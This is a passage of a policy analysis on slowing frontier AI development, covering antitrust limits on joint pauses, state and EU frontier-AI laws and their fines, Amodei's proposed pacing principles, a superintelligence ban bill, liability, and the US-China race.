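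Keeping the advantage from defecting small is the hardest condition to meet, and it may be getting harder. If a lead lasts only a few months, a company that races ahead gains a few months of extra sales. If AI starts to build its own successors, a small lead could grow by itself, and the company that broke an agreement might never need its rivals' cooperation again. The prospectus suggests that Anthropic expects something like this. A waiting period between models would reduce the advantage, but Anthropic's 14-day period binds only Anthropic.

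Chinese companies complicate all five conditions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they could give up some of that lead and still stay ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the danger very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than an American agreement could last. He wants the United States to pause AI research and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Someone who expects alignment to take a year or less could settle for the American agreement.

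### What competition law allows

Even companies that trusted each other couldn't simply agree on a pace, because American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or cut output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release no new models before March, a court might well treat this as an agreement to cut output, because customers would get worse products than they would have if the companies had competed.

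The companies couldn't rely on safety as a defence. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price when bidding for work. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering, much as critics of the AI race argue that it leads to dangerous AI. The Supreme Court rejected the society's argument in 1978, holding that the law assumes competition is good and that anyone who wants an exception must ask Congress.

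Authorities have good reason to be suspicious of joint delays. In 1969 the American government accused the country's largest carmakers of agreeing to hold back devices that reduce pollution, and the carmakers settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. In both cases the alleged agreement would have saved the companies money and left the public with dirtier air. An AI pause would be meant to protect the public, but a regulator would want proof that it wasn't a way to spend less on research while charging the same prices.

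Several things the companies did in 2026 are much safer legally. A company may slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, even if it hopes rivals will copy it. Competitors may also jointly ask the government for rules that would limit competition, so the employees' petition raised no problem of this kind. Shared safety tests are usually lawful too, as long as they are open to everyone and each company decides for itself when to release its models.

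Altman's idea of coordinating a pause with rivals is riskier, and so is a public offer to slow down if others do. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, has acted against companies that invited rivals to raise prices with them, even when no rival accepted. Nobody knows whether it would treat an offer to delay an AI model the same way.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme that shows where the line might fall. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and one whose model fails pauses some of its work and notifies the others. The others then pause related work, and everyone resumes once adequate safeguards are in place. In the mildest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This version carries the least legal risk but is the easiest to abandon. Developers can rely on each other more if they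 sign a contract to pause together, but this carries more legal risk because it is an agreement between competitors to stop work.

A company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, but that takes time, and a favourable answer doesn't stop customers from suing. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, with a regulator to check that companies don't use them to keep prices high. Or it could have the regulator set the limits itself, so the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

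## What laws on frontier AI developers change

A law can bind every developer in its territory, unlike a boycott or a voluntary pause. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models. These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do about safety, though the EU can also order a company to take a model off the market. None of them limits how fast a company may develop AI.

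### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts similar duties on companies of the same size but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

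In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups Illinois' SB 315 with these two as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Anthropic supported all three. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a more detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would supply evidence for better rules later. Starting with disclosure is a fair answer to the argument that regulators know too little, because they need much less knowledge to demand a report than to set a safety standard.

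SB 53 lets each company write its own framework and rewrite it later, even to weaken it, though the company can't quietly ignore it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and the law required only that it publish the new version with its reasons. New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version left out this ban.

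The EU's AI Act goes further. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine the developer.

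| Law | Maximum fine | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |

Developers can show they comply with the EU's rules by following a code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This promise could delay a launch, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

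### Would a fine stop a company from rushing?

Three percent of a year's turnover is what a company takes in during 0.03 × 365, or about eleven, days. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if

gain from breaking it > chance of a fine × size of the fine

If breaking the rule lets a company release a model a month early, even a fine it is certain to receive deters it only when that month is worth less than eleven days' turnover.

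Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year, which makes the maximum fine about $2 billion. In the last section's invented example, a new model eventually brings in an extra $5 billion a quarter. If customers would wait for the model, a month's delay would lose the company about $1.7 billion, so the fine would deter it from launching on time only if it thought the chance of being fined was above 82 percent. If the delay would let a rival take a tenth of Anthropic's customers for a year, launching on time would be worth $6.8 billion, and even the certainty of the maximum fine wouldn't deter it.

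These sums are revenue, not profit. If half of the extra revenue is spent on computing power, the gain in the first case falls to about $0.8 billion and a 41 percent chance of a fine is enough. But the EU calculates the fine from turnover in the previous financial year. If a company has tripled its turnover since then, the maximum fine equals less than four days of its current turnover.

The American fines are tiny by comparison. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. But the state laws don't forbid early launches, so their fines only have to outweigh the cost of publishing a report. A $1 million fine may well be enough to make a company file routine paperwork. It is much less likely to make a company report an incident that could cost it a large contract, though a company caught hiding an incident would also face angry customers and lawsuits.

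### Keeping a model off the market

A company can treat a fine as a cost of launching early, but it gains little from being first with a model it can't sell. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The cost of losing a market depends on its size. If a company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing that market for 55 days costs it about as much as the maximum fine, and losing it for a year costs a fifth of its annual revenue. If rivals can keep selling, some of its customers may never come back.

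This power applies to every company that sells in the EU, including Chinese ones, so it comes closer to a common rule than an American state law does. But it affects sales more than development. A company can keep training its next model and using it internally while the Commission examines the last one, or it can launch everywhere else first. The Commission also can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Officials may hesitate to order a ban unless the danger is serious, because a ban deprives European customers of a product they want.

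The US government can restrict access to AI models quickly. Late on a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security concerns but didn't define them. The power to act this quickly could stop a dangerous launch, but an official could also use it to punish a company for its politics. That month, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but only over four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and with protection against favouritism.

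### Congress and the states

American companies and the Trump administration have spent more effort trying to stop states from regulating AI than trying to pass a federal law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, an example of what lawyers call federal preemption. According to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*, Amodei said that a ban without a federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds", because states couldn't act and there would be no national policy. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

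President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate to oppose HB 286, a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee unanimously, but it died in the Senate. Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator.

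In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, according to the privacy group EPIC, neither a president nor the commission can cancel state laws. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one before any court had decided the question.

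The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law. A draft they released in June would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws.

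On 19 November Trahan proposed a floor instead, under which states could keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident, New York could still require reports within 72 hours. The comparison would be harder if a state required faster reports but about fewer kinds of incident, and someone would have to decide which law protects people better. The new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Politico's reporting in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

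Technology companies want one national standard. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue if people adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, very few of which concern frontier developers. A company that can meet New York's 72-hour deadline can also meet California's 15-day one, so the frontier laws conflict much less than the estimate might suggest.

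The group's president, Matt Schruers, has a better argument about other AI laws. He told a panel on 1 December that some states require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data that would let them do it, and that such contradictions are hardest for small businesses to manage (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia, on the same panel, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks and the states to handle matters such as fraud and children's safety. He objected to freezing state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

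By 4 December Congress had passed no law on frontier AI developers. Under a June executive order, companies may choose to share models with the government before release. The White House accord is also voluntary.

### Amodei's five principles

In June Amodei wanted the government to treat frontier models like aircraft, which must pass inspection before they carry passengers. On 30 November he went further and proposed limits on the pace of development. Diario TI details the five principles in his outline of a law.

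1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
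3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors have.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability until safety had improved enough to match. An agency would set the levels, and Amodei proposed no figures.

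The first three principles concern information and safeguards, although the second includes a power to stop work. The last two would restrict speed directly, which no existing law does. They would also apply to every frontier company, and Amodei argued that a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public.

As with Anthropic's 14-day rule, researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. A 90-day wait would therefore delay their work by 15 days if the new model made research 20 percent faster, 45 days if it doubled the speed and 81 days if it multiplied the speed by ten. The rule would matter most in full recursive self-improvement, where each model builds the next without human help. If each successor needed its immediate predecessor, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, compared with 26 under Anthropic's 14-day wait.

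The effect of the waiting period depends on how "much more capable" is defined. Suppose a regulator applied the wait to any model at least 20 percent better than the one before it. A company could make ten improvements of 15 percent each and end up with a model about four times as good (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05) without waiting. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period, but it would need a reliable way to measure capability. The fifth principle has the same problem.

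Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators can judge models one by one, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reports. This is a serious objection to relying on tests alone, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which gives people time to study a new model even if nobody can yet say what is wrong with it.

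Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked most of the proposals but didn't trust Anthropic to support them. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Amodei now says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and that he will make passing one a top priority. Bullock sensibly suggested testing this by writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

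### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

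In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose much harsher penalties than those in existing laws: up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A month's extra revenue can't make up for a company's abolition, and a manager who might go to prison has a personal reason to refuse an order to rush.

Such severe penalties need a precise definition of the crime. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most writers use the word for AI far beyond human ability, so the ban would also cover AI well below that level. Some people would say that today's best models already match humans on a broad range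 of tasks. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A court would need to know which definition applies before it closed a company.

Casar also said the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans". Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement too, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes companies can build AI safely, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

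The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have since won both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats will take control in January, but Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown. Overriding his veto would take two thirds of each house, or about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need many Republican votes even if every Democrat backed the bill.

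### Would rules protect the biggest companies?

Regulation often helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. In a 2019 essay for *The Economist*, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that making internet platforms police their users strengthens the largest ones, because only they can afford to do it, and he preferred to increase competition instead. Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen made a similar case for start-ups in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), which called bad government policy the greatest threat start-ups face. In *The Blaze*, Czerniawski applied the argument to Amodei, saying that his company could absorb the costs of pacing rules and influence common standards more easily than a newcomer could.

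Fixed compliance costs hurt small companies more. A law that costs $10 million a year to comply with would take 0.015 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, 2 percent of the revenue of a company making $500 million, and half the revenue of one making $20 million. That is why the California and New York laws apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and why Amodei wants his proposed law to cover only frontier companies. Any start-up that could afford to train a frontier model could also afford to comply.

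Unlike paperwork, a limit on capability would restrain the leader first, while companies below the limit could keep improving until they reached it. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose some of their lead to smaller rivals, so they would have little reason to want a limit if their aim were to keep competitors out. The leaders could still benefit if the agency let them keep selling models they had already released but made newcomers go through a long approval process for equally capable ones.

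The greater danger is that the companies will shape the rules. A regulator needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them work or have worked for the companies it would regulate. Those companies also know best which tests their models will pass. Bullock's account of Anthropic's October draft is a reason to take this seriously, though the draft would have weakened the government's power to block models, so in this case the company's influence pushed toward too little regulation, not too much. Congress could reduce the problem by paying testers from public funds and publishing their results.

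### Is liability enough?

Some people think that courts can make companies careful without any new regulator. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 proposal by Dean Ball, relies mainly on the common law, which already lets people sue companies for harm. Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, thought that detailed government instructions on how to reduce frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solved. He would also require large developers to disclose their safety methods, and would bar states for three years from passing several kinds of AI law.

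Liability can succeed where customers fail. In the example from the section on buyers, subscribers had little selfish reason to pay for a safeguard that mostly protected strangers, but a court might give the company a reason to add it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is careless if it fails to take a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. In that example B is $10 million a year, the safeguard reduces P by 0.1 percentage points and L is $100 billion, so P × L is $100 million. A company that left out the safeguard would be negligent and could owe the victims up to $100 billion.

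A company can be liable for carelessness even when its rivals are equally careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, the owners of two tugboats argued that hardly any tugs carried radios to receive storm warnings. The court held them liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Liability could therefore discourage companies from lowering their safety standards to compete.

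Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose an AI has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. A developer worth $1.75 trillion would expect to lose at most $1.75 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $5 billion on removing the danger, even though this would prevent $10 billion of expected harm.

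Victims also have to prove what went wrong, which is hard when the evidence is on a company's computers. Disclosure laws and outside evaluators would help them, so liability and regulation can strengthen each other. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting "regulation *in addition to* existing product liability rules", with no protection from lawsuits for companies that merely comply with the regulations. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

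### Would an American rule hand the lead to China?

An American limit on the speed of AI development would bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not their Chinese rivals. How much this matters depends partly on the size of the American lead. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

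The table shows how many months it would take for the American lead to disappear if the two countries are now advancing equally fast and only American companies slow down.

| American lead at the start | 20% slower | Half speed | Complete pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 months | 35 | 14 | 7 |
| 12 months | 60 | 24 | 12 |

If each new model doubled the speed of research and companies normally started a new one every 26 weeks, Amodei's 90-day wait would make each cycle 45 days longer. That would slow progress by about 20 percent, which puts the wait in the first column. A seven-month lead would then last almost three years, so the objection is much weaker against this rule than against a long pause.

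The table leaves out factors that could lengthen or shorten the lead. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they might slow down too if there were less to copy. They might also speed up if they saw a chance to overtake. If AI starts to accelerate its own development, whichever developer is ahead at that moment may widen its lead, so being a few months ahead could matter much more than it does now.

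The United States can also protect its lead by limiting China's access to chips. The Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped by then. Nvidia says it has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. Members of both parties want tighter controls in the annual defence bill. People who oppose safety rules because of China should be at least as worried about these sales, which would help Chinese developers without making any American model safer.

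The objection also assumes that China is racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it to. They warn that the United States might lose such a race, that it could lead to a war, and that humanity could lose control of the AI whichever country won. The last danger most weakens the case for racing, because a lead over China is worth little if the United States can't control the AI it has built.

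Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages developers to cut corners, makes it harder for countries to talk to each other, and may start a race. In the first section's assurance game, being careful was the better choice only if a player thought the other was more than 50 percent likely to be careful too. If speeches about winning lower a country's estimate from 60 to 40 percent, its best choice switches from care to speed, even though the technology and the other country's plans haven't changed.

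Both governments talk about AI as a contest between countries. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's first essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei made that criticism easy by asking for both cooperation with China on safety and continued limits on its access to chips. The limits may still be worth having because they gain time if China refuses to cooperate, but they make it harder to persuade China that a slowdown is about safety.

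Sanders thinks the two countries could reach an agreement anyway, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also favour cooperation, but note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Inspectors could more easily count the chips in large data centres. They would then know how much computing power a country has, but not how it is using it.
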